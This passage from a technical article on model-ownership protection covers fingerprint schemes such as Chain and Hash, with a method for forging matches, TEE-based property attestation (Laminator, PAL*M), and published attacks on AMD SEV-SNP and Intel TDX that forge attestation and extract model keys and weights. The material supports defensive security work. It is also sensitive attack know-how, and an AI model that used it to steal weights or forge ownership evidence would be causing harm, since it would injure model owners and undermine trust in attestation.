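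The most practical countermeasure that Liu and colleagues discuss is a control test, in which the judge trains several unrelated models and runs the accuser's examples on them too. If the test also identifies those models as copies, the judge rejects the claim. The judge could also choose the examples itself, but owners who train fingerprints into their models would then have to involve the judge before every release. In one experiment, making a model resistant to adversarial examples reduced the matches from 94% to 33%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.

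### Chain and Hash

Russinovich and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, make false claims harder by taking away the accuser's freedom to choose the responses. Their method, Chain and Hash, works as follows:

1. The owner writes ten secret questions and a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Absolutely".
2. For each question, the owner computes a hash of that question together with all ten questions and the whole list.
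3. The last byte of the hash is a number from 0 to 255, which selects a reply from the list.
4. The owner trains the model to give the selected reply to each question.

To make a claim, the owner reveals the questions and the list, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Changing one word in one question changes all ten hashes, so an accuser cannot adjust the pairs one at a time to fit a model's existing answers.

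The test counts a model as a copy if it gives the secret reply to at least two of the ten questions. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unmarked model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving any particular reply, which makes the probability of a false match about one in 22,000. A marked model that gives each secret reply 90% of the time passes the test more than 99.99% of the time. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) repeated the test on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The marked versions gave seven to nine of the ten secret replies, and the unmarked versions gave none.

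Because the threshold is low, a copy can still be identified after it has been changed. When Russinovich and colleagues had another language model paraphrase every answer, only two of the ten fingerprints still worked, just enough to meet the threshold.

The same threshold also helps a dishonest accuser, who needs only two of the ten replies to match. Russinovich and colleagues argue that forgery is infeasible because the chance of matching k replies by luck is (1/256)ᵏ, but that argument holds only if all ten must match. An accuser could pick ten questions that the competitor's model already answers with replies on the list, and then shuffle the list. Each shuffle produces new hashes and gives every question another 1-in-256 chance of matching. At least two will match in about one shuffle out of 1,500, so an ordinary computer can find such a shuffle in well under a second without querying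 the model again.

Requiring eight matches would raise the average number of shuffles to about 4 × 10¹⁷. A freshly marked model with a 90% chance of matching on each question would still pass 93% of the time, but one with paraphrased answers would fail.

Chain and Hash therefore needs a prior commitment as well, so that the accuser cannot shuffle the list after seeing the competitor's model. Russinovich and colleagues settle disputes by looking for the fingerprints in the earliest public version of the model. This works when an owner has published its model and someone else has fine-tuned it, because the later party's fingerprints will be missing from the original. It does not help against shuffled lists, which fit the original equally well. It also does not help an owner who ships only encrypted weights and so has no public version to check.

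An accuser could still keep shuffling a list until it fits the answers that most models give, then commit to it early. The control test on unrelated models would expose that. A judge should therefore ask for a timestamped commitment, responses that come from a hash, and no matches on unrelated models.

### Running the test in private

Every test described so far reveals fingerprints to the suspect or the judge. A TEE could allow the two sides to run the test without showing each other anything secret. The procedure might look like this:

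1. The accuser and the suspect agree on a test program and its measurement.
2. A neutral party runs the program in a TEE. After checking its attestation, the accuser sends the encrypted fingerprints and the suspect sends the encrypted weights.
3. The program checks the fingerprints against the accuser's earlier commitment.
4. It runs the prompts on the suspect's model and on several unrelated models, and counts the matches.
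5. It signs a record containing the counts and the hashes of the model and the fingerprints, and then deletes its inputs.

The accuser can reuse the prompts because the suspect never sees them. The suspect's weights also stay hidden from the accuser, so a false accusation does not expose them.

However, the suspect has to cooperate, perhaps because a contract or a court requires it. The suspect could also hand over a different model from the one its service uses. To rule this out, the service would have to run in a TEE and attach a signed hash of its model to its answers, so that the judge could compare that hash with the one in the test record. The program should also limit how often a suspect can submit weights. Otherwise, the suspect could keep altering and resubmitting its model until no matches remained.

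### Laminator

The signed record in this procedure is an example of property attestation, in which a TEE certifies a fact about a model as well as the software that the TEE is running. Researchers developed the idea mainly for regulators and customers. Companies often publish model cards, short documents that describe how they trained a model and how well it performs, but readers have to trust that these are accurate.

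*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen et al., 2024) uses an SGX enclave to make such statements verifiable. To prove an accuracy score, for example, the enclave loads the model and the test data, hashes each, runs the test, and hashes the score. The processor then signs a report containing these hashes and the measurement of the program. Someone who knows what the program does can conclude that this model got this score on this data, without seeing the model. Laminator can also attest which data and settings produced a model, how an attribute such as sex is distributed in a dataset, and which model gave a particular answer.

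The enclave has to do this work anyway, so attestation usually adds little time. Asokan, one of Laminator's developers, reports in the presentation *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* that attestation added at most 0.32% to training time and 0.35% to testing time. For a single answer it added between 39% and 3,955%, because a small classifier answers much faster than the processor can produce a report. The developers reduced this to between 0.17% and 1.17% by attesting a signing key once and then using it to sign each answer.

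Proofs that rely on mathematics alone remove the need to trust the processor's manufacturer, but they are far slower. Asokan cites about 13 minutes to prove one answer from a language model and 15 minutes for one step of training an image model. Liu and colleagues reject such proofs as a defence against false claims because covering a model's training would take too much computation. A TEE could make this defence practical if the attested program also picked the test examples at random, so that the accuser could not supply its own.

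### PAL\*M and datasets that do not fit

Laminator runs only on the processor and handles only small models. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to large generative models, using an Intel TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. It includes the GPU's attestation in its evidence and adds operations such as fine-tuning, quantisation and whole chat sessions.

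The training data for these models can be too large for protected memory, so it stays on the host's disk and the program reads records as it needs them. PAL\*M hashes each record when reading it, because if it hashed the whole dataset at the start, the host could change a record before training.

Training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. It turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers together, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a 2,048-bit prime. As a small example, suppose three records give 3, 5 and 4, and the prime is 7. The product is 60 in any order, and the remainder is 4. If the host replaces the last record with one that gives 6, the product is 90 and the remainder is 6, so the change can be detected.

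The host could still try to send record 9 when the program asks for record 5, and vice versa. This would change the order of training but not the product. PAL\*M prevents this by adding the requested position to each record before hashing it.

A published dataset usually comes with an ordinary hash, which will not match the multiset hash. PAL\*M can compute both hashes and sign a statement that they come from the same data. This takes 3.65 milliseconds per record, and the owner has to do it only once for each dataset.

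Chantasantitam and colleagues report their overheads as a share of the total running time. The table below, calculated from their measured times, instead shows how much longer each job takes with property attestation than without it in the same TEE. These figures exclude the slowdown from confidential mode itself.

| Operation | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset on the host's disk |
|---|---|---|
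| Measuring how an attribute is distributed | 0.02% | 74% |
| Preprocessing a dataset | 0.4% | 60% |
| Training GPT-2, with 124 million parameters | 0.01% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1% to 0.2% | 1% to 2% |
| Testing those models on multiple-choice questions | 1% to 3% | 8% to 13% |
| Testing those models on translation | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.2% to 0.5% |

The values in the last column differ widely because hashing a record from disk always takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds, while the time spent on the other work varies. Fine-tuning on a record takes 200 to 380 milliseconds, so hashing adds little time by comparison, but preprocessing a record takes only about 4 milliseconds.

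Attesting a chat session of 50 prompts added 4% to 13%. Attesting single answers took up to three times as long as producing them without attestation, mainly because PAL\*M also has to hash the model. The paper's summary gives an overhead below 11% for common operations, but two of its results are slightly higher, at 11.2% and 11.4% of the total time.

These measurements suggest that a private fingerprint test would be quick. A list of 1,024 prompts fits easily in protected memory, so most of the extra time would go into hashing the model. PAL\*M spent about 27 seconds on measurements for a 15 GB model. At that rate, measuring the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take a little over four minutes.

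The prototype uses only one GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work. They checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of the protocol for attacks, but excluded side channels and physical attacks. A host that can forge attestation reports could forge any of these records.

PAL\*M also measures its own software only at launch. Chantasantitam (2026) warns in *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems* that this kind of attestation does not detect an attacker who later corrupts the weights in memory or loads a malicious version of the model. In an ownership test, a suspect who found a flaw in the program could swap in clean weights after the program had hashed the real ones. The thesis proposes EVOLVE, which monitors memory accesses while the program runs and records whether the right code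 produced the output. The evidence for EVOLVE so far comes from a small test with classifiers.

### What a signed record proves

A signed record from a TEE proves that a specific program ran on specific inputs and produced a specific output, but not that the person who supplied the inputs had any right to them. A thief who fine-tunes a stolen model in a genuine TEE will still get a valid record of the fine-tuning.

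Duddu and colleagues allow for this by separating facts that a program can compute from those it cannot, such as where a dataset came from. For facts a program cannot compute, they rely on certificates from outside parties, which are only as reliable as their issuers. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends that every signed claim about a model identify who made the claim, so that the reader can decide whether to trust that party.

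Legal title depends on facts that a hash does not record, including employment contracts, licences for the training data, and the terms of any public model that the owner started from. A fingerprint match suggests that one model descends from another, but the service may have a valid licence, or may have bought the copy in good faith from someone who had no right to sell it.

Signed records can still help an owner in a dispute. PAL\*M's record of fine-tuning includes the model's hash before and after. If the thief relies on such a record, the first hash is that of the stolen model, and the owner can match it to their own earlier training record. The thief could leave the fine-tuning record out, but would then have no account of where the weights came from. An owner who wants this evidence has to collect it during training, because a TEE cannot later attest to work it did not run.

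## What a host can do with software alone

Key release and signed ownership records rely on the processor to keep the host out of the TEE. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published four software-only attacks that defeat this protection on AMD's SEV-SNP processors. SEV-SNP is meant to withstand a host that controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, so AMD has been fixing the flaws these attacks exploit. AMD plans no fix for attacks on the memory bus because they require physical access, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

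### The table that records who owns each page

Encryption stops the host from reading a confidential virtual machine's memory, but the host could still overwrite an encrypted page or put back an old copy. SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table, which has an entry for every 4 KB page of memory. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde explain in *BREAKFAST* that each entry records the page's owner and the address where the owner expects to find it. The processor checks the entry on each access and blocks the hypervisor from writing to a confidential virtual machine's page because the owner doesn't match.

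The table can be very large, so it is stored in ordinary memory, where its own entries have to protect it. They cannot protect anything until they are in place, and *RMPocalypse*, an attack from October 2025, exploited this gap. The Platform Security Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip that runs only firmware signed by AMD, writes the first entries.

The security processor also keeps a record for each confidential virtual machine, containing its launch measurement and its policy, including whether debug mode is on. The record is encrypted, but it too is stored in ordinary memory and depends on the table to stop the host from changing it.

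A host that defeats the table can use this record to turn on debug mode after a virtual machine has passed attestation, and then have the security processor decrypt the machine's memory. It can also launch its own program and replace that program's measurement with the measurement of a harmless one, so that the security processor signs a genuine report that describes the wrong software.

### Fabricked

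Fabricked, which became public in April 2026, stops the security processor from filling in the table. An AMD server chip consists of several pieces joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric, which sends each memory request either to main memory or to a device such as a graphics card. Because devices differ between motherboards, the motherboard's firmware sets up the device routes each time the machine starts. The host can replace this firmware, so AMD's threat model treats it as untrusted.

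The firmware is supposed to lock the routes when it has finished. Malicious firmware can leave out the two calls that do this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found in *FABRICKED* that the network checks device routes before memory routes. If the host creates a device route that covers the table's location, the security processor's writes never reach memory. The table stays full of zeros, but SEV-SNP still reports a successful start.

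Suppose the hospital from the earlier example wants to keep its licensed 70-billion-parameter model without paying. It could run its own program and forge the report to show the approved program's measurement. The company would then send the decryption key to software that saves the weights to disk. The forged report would also defeat the check that matches the processor to a confidential GPU, because that check is performed by the approved program, which would not be running.

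Alternatively, the hospital could launch the approved program normally and turn on debug mode afterwards. The encrypted weights are already on its disk, so it would only have to find the key in protected memory, which is typically 32 bytes long, rather than copy out 140 GB of weights.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw at 5.9 out of 10. The score reflects damage to integrity but no loss of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues could use the flaw to read the victim's memory. A model owner who ranks flaws by score would therefore underestimate this one.

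### BreakFAST and Staleus

BreakFAST, which followed in May 2026, redirects the security processor's writes to places the host cannot write to itself. The hypervisor routinely asks the security processor to do jobs such as moving a virtual machine's page, and chooses the addresses involved. The hypervisor can also change the addresses at which some of the chip's internal components respond. Giersfeld and colleagues made one such component's addresses overlap the memory of a virtual machine they controlled, then requested a routine operation at an address in the overlap. The write went to the component with the highest privilege on the chip.

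Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because a trusted party uses its authority on behalf of an untrusted one. It gave the team control over settings for the whole chip. They switched off the check that keeps devices out of protected memory, then forged attestation reports and turned on debug mode. Each attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds.

XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports a 100% success rate on AMD processors from two recent generations, one Zen 4 and one Zen 5. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor but doesn't have to modify the motherboard's firmware, so a rogue administrator at a cloud company could carry out the attack without being able to replace firmware. AMD (2026) assigned BreakFAST two vulnerability numbers and rated the more serious vulnerability 8.5 because it might let an attacker run code on the security processor.

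XCA's *Staleus* (2026) gets the same results by exploiting the processor's caches, which hold recently used data before it goes back to main memory. Normally the security processor reads the newest version of any data, whether it is in a cache or in memory. The paper describes a setting that a hypervisor can change so that the security processor ignores the other cores' caches. The security processor then reads out-of-date values from memory, and the caches can later overwrite what it has written. The attack forged a virtual machine's measurement and policy, again with a 100% success rate.

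### Mior

Mior, made public in November 2026, attacks the same start-up step as Fabricked. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), it redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team used a graphics card's memory. They believe the security processor reads back the values it writes to check them, and the card could return the right ones. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table stayed uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself.

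The team then turned on debug mode for a virtual machine that had it disabled, and read and wrote its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one. The malicious machine's attestation reports then described the harmless software.

Mior has more preconditions than BreakFAST. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card. The researchers also modified the firmware to leave the routing settings unlocked. They tested only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, but consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. A customer who runs a licensed model on its own server could meet all of these conditions, though an outsider who breaks into a cloud company would find them hard to meet.

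The fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior, which the team describes as a separate flaw. The Hacker News reported on 13 November that AMD had listed new firmware for the security processor, dated 12 August, and planned to give server makers the full platform update in December. Fixes for embedded chips will come later.

### Skyfall reads what the processor leaves behind

Skyfall, published by a team from ETH Zurich and Google in the same week as Mior, reads secrets from the processor's cache without interfering with the ownership table. The cache is divided into sets, each with several slots. To save time, the processor uses a short hash of the address to predict which slot holds the data it needs, then checks the full address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly work with the wrong data. It discards the result, but the timing of later instructions can reveal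 what the data was.

AMD disclosed a group of such flaws, called Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025. *SKYFALL* extends them. Researchers already knew that the hashes covered the virtual addresses that ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL* shows that they also cover the physical addresses used for protected data, so an attacker can choose an ordinary address whose hash matches that of a secret one.

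The hypervisor gets the secret into the cache by making a confidential virtual machine fail to start. Before the failure, the processor caches part of the machine's saved state, and it then skips the usual clean-up. The researchers recovered register values (the numbers a processor core is working on) and a disk-encryption key. They also recovered decrypted microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, and data from a protected area used by system firmware.

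The team made the key easier to recover than it would be in practice by changing the virtual machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead use SEV-Step, a known technique for advancing a virtual machine a little at a time, until the key appears. Skyfall can read the machine's main memory only to a limited extent, but this limit does little to protect a model's weights, because their key also passes through the registers when the program decrypts them.

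AMD released microcode for Skyfall on 12 August and planned to send server makers the platform update in November. The following table shows what the owner could lose from each attack.

| Attack | What the host must control | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Weights and trust in attestation |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Weights and trust in attestation |
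| Staleus | Hypervisor | Weights and trust in attestation |
| Mior | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and an attached device | Weights and trust in attestation |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Keys, and through them the weights |

Fingerprints are usually safer than the weights. If a customer steals its own marked copy, the fingerprints stay in it, so the owner can recognise the copy later. But if the host attacks the machine that added the fingerprints, the owner loses both the fingerprints and the unmarked model.

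*StackWarp*, published in January 2026 by the German research centre CISPA, describes another recent attack on SEV-SNP. The attack changes a running virtual machine's stack pointer, the number a program uses to find its temporary data and the place to return to after each subroutine. This can make an approved program behave in unapproved ways without changing the launch measurement.

### Leaks without a break-in

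A host can also learn about a model through side channels, by watching the TEE from outside. It doesn't need to bypass the ownership table to do this, and AMD does not promise to close these channels.

**Memory-access patterns** mainly reveal a model's architecture. The hypervisor manages the server's memory, so it can block a page and note when the virtual machine next needs it. A layer with a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights fills 8,192 pages, so a host that sees the program read that many in a row can guess the layer's size. The pattern usually doesn't reveal the weights' values, because ordinary matrix multiplication reads every weight in the same order whatever its value. Software that skips zeros to save time is an exception.

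Leaking the architecture does little harm to an owner who fine-tuned a public model, since that architecture is already public. If the design is private, the leak gives the host a starting point for training a copy.

**Timing** provides similar information. A long step suggests a large layer or a long prompt, and the processor's built-in counters can reveal more about what the program is doing. SNPeek, an open-source toolkit, collects such measurements on SEV-SNP machines and uses machine learning to estimate how much they reveal. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026) describes all of the toolkit's techniques as known, documented and outside AMD's published threat model.

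**Repeated ciphertexts** can reveal more, including information about the weights. SEV-SNP always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Suppose a program replaces a layer's negative outputs with zero and stores the results at a fixed address. Whenever a block of those results is all zeros, the host sees the same ciphertext. Over many queries, it learns when those outputs were zero, which depends on the weights and the inputs. *HyperTheft*, a 2024 attack on neural networks in TEEs, used ciphertext leaks to recover model weights.

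Wilke notes in a dissertation on memory encryption that Intel's SGX and TDX stop host software from reading or writing the ciphertext, which prevents straightforward use of this leak. AMD's SEV-SNP by default stops only writing.

Instead of waiting for ciphertexts to repeat, the host can also make the processor produce new ones. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) exploits the hypervisor's ability to move encrypted pages. When a page moves, the processor encrypts it again for its new address, and the host can compare the result with the ciphertexts of known values. The attack recovered keys and passwords. A host that obtains the key to a model's weights can decrypt them, because it already has the encrypted copy.

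AMD's Zen 5 processors offer two defences. Ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, and counter virtualisation stops the leak through the processor's counters. Ciphertext hiding is optional, so an owner should insist on it, but it doesn't stop the attacks on the ownership table. Mior's debug-mode and attestation tests both worked with ciphertext hiding switched on.

AMD also advises developers to write constant-time code, whose running time and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. For a model, this mainly means avoiding shortcuts such as skipping zeros. A confidential GPU reduces the ciphertext leak too, because intermediate results stay in memory that the host can't read even in encrypted form. The host can still see the size and timing of transfers between the processor and the GPU.

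### Intel TDX

Most of these attacks target AMD, but *HECKLER* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) attacked both AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. It used interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop its current work and run a special routine. The hypervisor normally delivers interrupts to virtual machines. By sending false ones at chosen moments, it could make the virtual machine's own software change values that a program relied on, breaking both confidentiality and integrity.

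Staleus does not apply to TDX, which has no separate security processor as its root of trust. XCA calls it an open question whether Intel chips have a flaw like BreakFAST. Fabricked was originally meant to study how both Intel and AMD check their internal routing. It focused on AMD because Intel's checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, while AMD publishes documentation and some source code. AMD's list of flaws may therefore be longer partly because its processors are easier to examine.

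### Confidential GPUs and ordinary ones

A confidential GPU cannot protect the weights if the host can read the memory of the virtual machine that uses it. The program decrypts the weights in that memory before sending them to the GPU, and the GPU driver in the virtual machine holds the keys for the connection. A host that turns on debug mode through Mior or BreakFAST can read both the weights and the keys, even if the GPU works as designed.

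Many reports of attacks on NVIDIA hardware concern GPUs that have no confidential mode. In August 2026, for example, University of Toronto researchers disclosed GPUThor, a Rowhammer attack, which reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in a neighbouring row change. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the team changed bits on all four workstation GPUs they tested, which are from the Ampere generation and predate confidential mode.

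The attack also defeated error correction, the protection that NVIDIA recommends against Rowhammer. In a day of testing on one section of an RTX A6000's memory, error correction detected 11 errors that it could not repair and missed one. Each of these 11 errors stopped every program on the card until the card was reset. The attack also gained full administrator rights on the server.

Those rights are valuable to an outsider, but a malicious host already has them. On a machine without a confidential GPU, the host can read the weights directly from the GPU's memory anyway. GPUThor also requires the attacker to run a program on the target GPU. On a confidential GPU, the owner's approved software controls what runs, so the owner should not let it accept outside code.

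### What to check after a disclosure

The most useful defence is to refuse keys to machines with old firmware. This still helps when a host can forge attestation reports, because the attacks on the ownership table change the measurement but not the firmware version. AMD's security processor fills in the version itself and signs with a key that depends on both the chip and the version, so old firmware cannot sign as if it were new.

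The report gives separate version numbers for several parts of the firmware, and different fixes raise different numbers. AMD lists these minimums, in hexadecimal:

| Processor series | Fix released to server makers | Minimum for Fabricked | Minimum for BreakFAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | 2 December 2025 | SNP 0x1D, with mitigation bit 4 | SNP 0x1D, with mitigation bit 4 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | 15 December 2025 | SNP 0x1C | BL 0xC |
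| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 26 November 2025 | SNP 0x5 | TEE 0x2 |

An owner who checked only the SNP number on a Zen 5 machine could miss the BreakFAST fix. The StackWarp fix also requires a minimum microcode version, which is 4E or 51 for the EPYC 9005 processors listed in AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. None of these minimums covers Mior or Skyfall, so the owner has to add the values for those fixes and update the minimums with each new bulletin.

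The policy should also reject outdated reports, because the host may have restarted the machine with older firmware after the report was made. With the leases described earlier, an increase in the minimum firmware version takes effect at the next renewal, so the lease length limits how long a customer can keep running on firmware with a known flaw.

Customers can't install AMD's fix until their server maker turns it into an update, so the right deadline for requiring it varies from flaw to flaw. AMD gave server makers the Fabricked fix for the processors in the table about four months before the flaw became public, so a model owner could reasonably have required it on the day of disclosure. Mior became public before AMD had sent out the full platform update. Until a customer can install the update, a cautious owner would withhold new models from machines whose operator might attack them,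 and keep serving that customer from its own hardware.

Updating the firmware doesn't undo a theft. AMD launched the EPYC 9135 in October 2024 and released the Fabricked fix for that series more than a year later. A host that discovered the flaw independently could have used it throughout that time, and the later attestation reports would look normal. After a serious disclosure, the owner should therefore assume that secrets held on affected machines may have leaked, and replace them:

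- **Keys to the weights.** The owner encrypts the next version of the model with a new key. This cannot recover weights that have already leaked, but it stops an old key from opening the new version.
- **Private keys inside the TEE.** The program generates new ones after the update, and the owner stops accepting the old ones. Otherwise a stolen key could still sign false answers or help to divert an attested connection.
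- **Fingerprints.** If an affected machine added them, the owner trains new ones into the next release on an updated machine.
- **Signed records.** The owner repeats important tests, such as a comparison in an ownership dispute, because a host could have forged the originals.

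## What a host can do with physical access

AMD and Intel can fix most software flaws with new firmware, but firmware cannot change the wires between a processor and its memory. This limit matters most to a model owner who ships weights to a customer's building, because the customer is the most likely thief and has the machine. The hospital in the earlier example can open its own server at any time.

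In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) points out that Intel and AMD both exclude interposer attacks from those they promise to resist.

| Attack | Memory type | What the interposer does | What the researchers obtained | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
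| WireTap | DDR4 | Reads traffic | Intel SGX attestation keys | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes | SGX memory and forged AMD attestation | $50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Reads traffic | Intel attestation keys, and a program's signing keys on AMD | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards writes | Intel TDX memory and forged attestation | $159 in parts |

### Reading the memory bus

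WireTap, made public on 30 September 2025, only reads the traffic between the processor and the memory. The observer sees ciphertext and doesn't have the key. But because current server processors use deterministic encryption, the observer can build a dictionary of repeated values, as described earlier. Intel (2025) notes that WireTap did this for data that can take only a few values.

Model weights are a poor target for such a dictionary. The processor encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and a block holds eight 16-bit weights, so the same combination of weights rarely occurs twice at one address. It is easier to steal a short secret that the host can use to decrypt the weights or to convince the owner to send them.

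The researchers therefore targeted attestation keys. WireTap took less than 45 minutes to obtain a key that could sign false SGX reports, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The team used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its data in enclaves, and received the network's secret seed.

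WireTap worked only on DDR4, the older type of server memory. Four weeks later, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use. The equipment cost under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on a single enclave written by Intel. The enclave holds a private key that Intel has certified, and uses it to certify the keys that sign individual reports. Chuang and colleagues recovered the private key by watching the enclave produce one signature.

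To sign, the enclave picks a secret random number k and uses it in a long calculation. To save time, it processes k a few bits at a time, looking up a precomputed result for each group in a table. If it takes two bits at a time, the table has four entries, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. An observer who can recognise each entry's ciphertext can follow the lookups and recover k two bits at a time.

Once k is known, the private key follows from the signature itself. In simplified form, the signature s satisfies

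s = (z + r × d) / k

where d is the private key, and z and r are numbers that anyone can obtain from the signed message and the signature. Suppose z is 2, r is 3 and s is 5. Many pairs of d and k fit these values, so an outsider cannot tell which is right. But if the observer has seen that k is 4, then 5 × 4 = 2 + 3 × d, and d must be 6. The real calculation works with remainders after division by a very large prime, but the algebra is the same.

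The Intel machines had every update installed and held Intel's highest attestation status, UpToDate. Recent firmware is the best defence against the software attacks, but an owner who insisted on it would still have accepted these machines.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked an AMD Zen 5 server. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. The library's signing code was constant-time, as AMD recommends, but this didn't protect the keys because the secret still affected the data in memory. AMD's ciphertext hiding didn't protect them either, because it restricts only the hypervisor, not someone with physical access to the memory bus.

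### Passing GPU attestation without a confidential GPU

Once Chuang and colleagues had Intel's certified key, they could create their own attestation keys and sign any report. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed as UpToDate.

The researchers then tested dstack, a tool for running packaged programs in TDX virtual machines. They ran two applications without TEE protection, one of them a chat interface for a language model. To pass the GPU check, they presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer.

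The press report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes TEE.fail as defeating the protections of all three chipmakers. The attack defeats NVIDIA's protections only indirectly, because the TEE.fail team did not extract a key from a GPU or read its memory. As with Fabricked, a host that can forge the processor's report doesn't have to run the program that checks the GPU.

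The hospital could get the key to its licensed model in the same way, by sending the company a forged processor report and a borrowed GPU report.

Better protection for Intel's own enclave would not prevent attacks on other enclaves. In another test, Chuang and colleagues ignored attestation and read a private key directly from a Secret Network enclave. They used it to obtain the master key shared by every machine in the network. One compromised machine can expose a shared key, which is another reason to encrypt each customer's copy of the model with its own key.

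### Changing what the processor reads back

An interposer can also redirect memory accesses. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. This defeats Intel's start-up check for duplicate addresses because the redirection begins after the check has finished.

The attack works without breaking the encryption. Keysight (2025) explains that on Intel SGX, the researchers copied ciphertext from a victim's enclave into their own enclave, where the processor decrypted it. On AMD, they recorded the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a malicious one was starting, so AMD's security processor attested the malicious machine as genuine.

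Battering RAM works only on DDR4, because the way DDR5 sends addresses blocks the redirection. DDRop, which became public in September 2026, works on DDR5 by discarding writes instead of redirecting them. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it is the first active interposer attack on DDR5. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic, and they had to slow the memory down to do so.

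*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone blocks a write to memory, the old data stays in place and can still be read. The processor doesn't notice that the data is out of date, because current designs no longer guarantee freshness.

The team used this gap to forge a launch measurement on Intel TDX:

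1. The attacker starts a malicious virtual machine of its own and leaves carefully chosen data in a region of memory.
2. Intel's trusted firmware takes over that region for a page table, which lists the memory that the virtual machine may use. The firmware first writes blank entries to clear it.
3. The interposer discards those writes, so the old data stays and the processor treats it as valid entries.
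4. The entries give the malicious machine access to any address in memory, including the record that holds its own launch measurement.
5. It replaces the measurement with that of an approved program and requests an attestation report, which the hardware signs as usual.

The method worked every time. The attacker could also reach the records of other virtual machines, but those use different encryption keys, so anything written there decrypts to random values. Random values can still switch on debug mode, because it depends on a single bit that each attempt has a 50% chance of setting. The hypervisor can then copy out the victim's memory and restore the original record, leaving no sign in later attestation reports.

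Intel's optional cryptographic integrity mode adds a tag to each line of memory. This stops the attack on other virtual machines, because a line written with the wrong key fails the check. It doesn't stop a malicious machine from forging its own measurement, because the machine changes its record with its own key, so the tag is correct. The forged measurement is more serious for a model owner, since it is enough to obtain the key to the weights.

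De Meulemeester and colleagues put the cost of parts at $159 per device when building ten, excluding development and assembly. Someone can install the device in minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. The attacker must also control the hypervisor, as the hospital does on its own server.

### The dispute over physical threat models

Intel and AMD say these attacks are outside what they promised. Intel writes in *TEE.fail* (2025), its advisory on the DDR5 attack, that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". It replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption gives "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", and therefore declined to give either attack an official vulnerability number. AMD likewise says of TEE.fail that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP."

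A vendor may still fix a flaw that falls outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access, which AMD fixed with new firmware as an extra precaution. But Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change how its current processors encrypt memory, so servers already sold will remain vulnerable to TEE.fail for as long as they run.

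The researchers reply that vendors and service providers sell TEEs as protection from the operator, the person most able to open the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider". Intel (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads. The Confidential Computing Consortium, as noted earlier, also wants the technology to address basic physical attacks.

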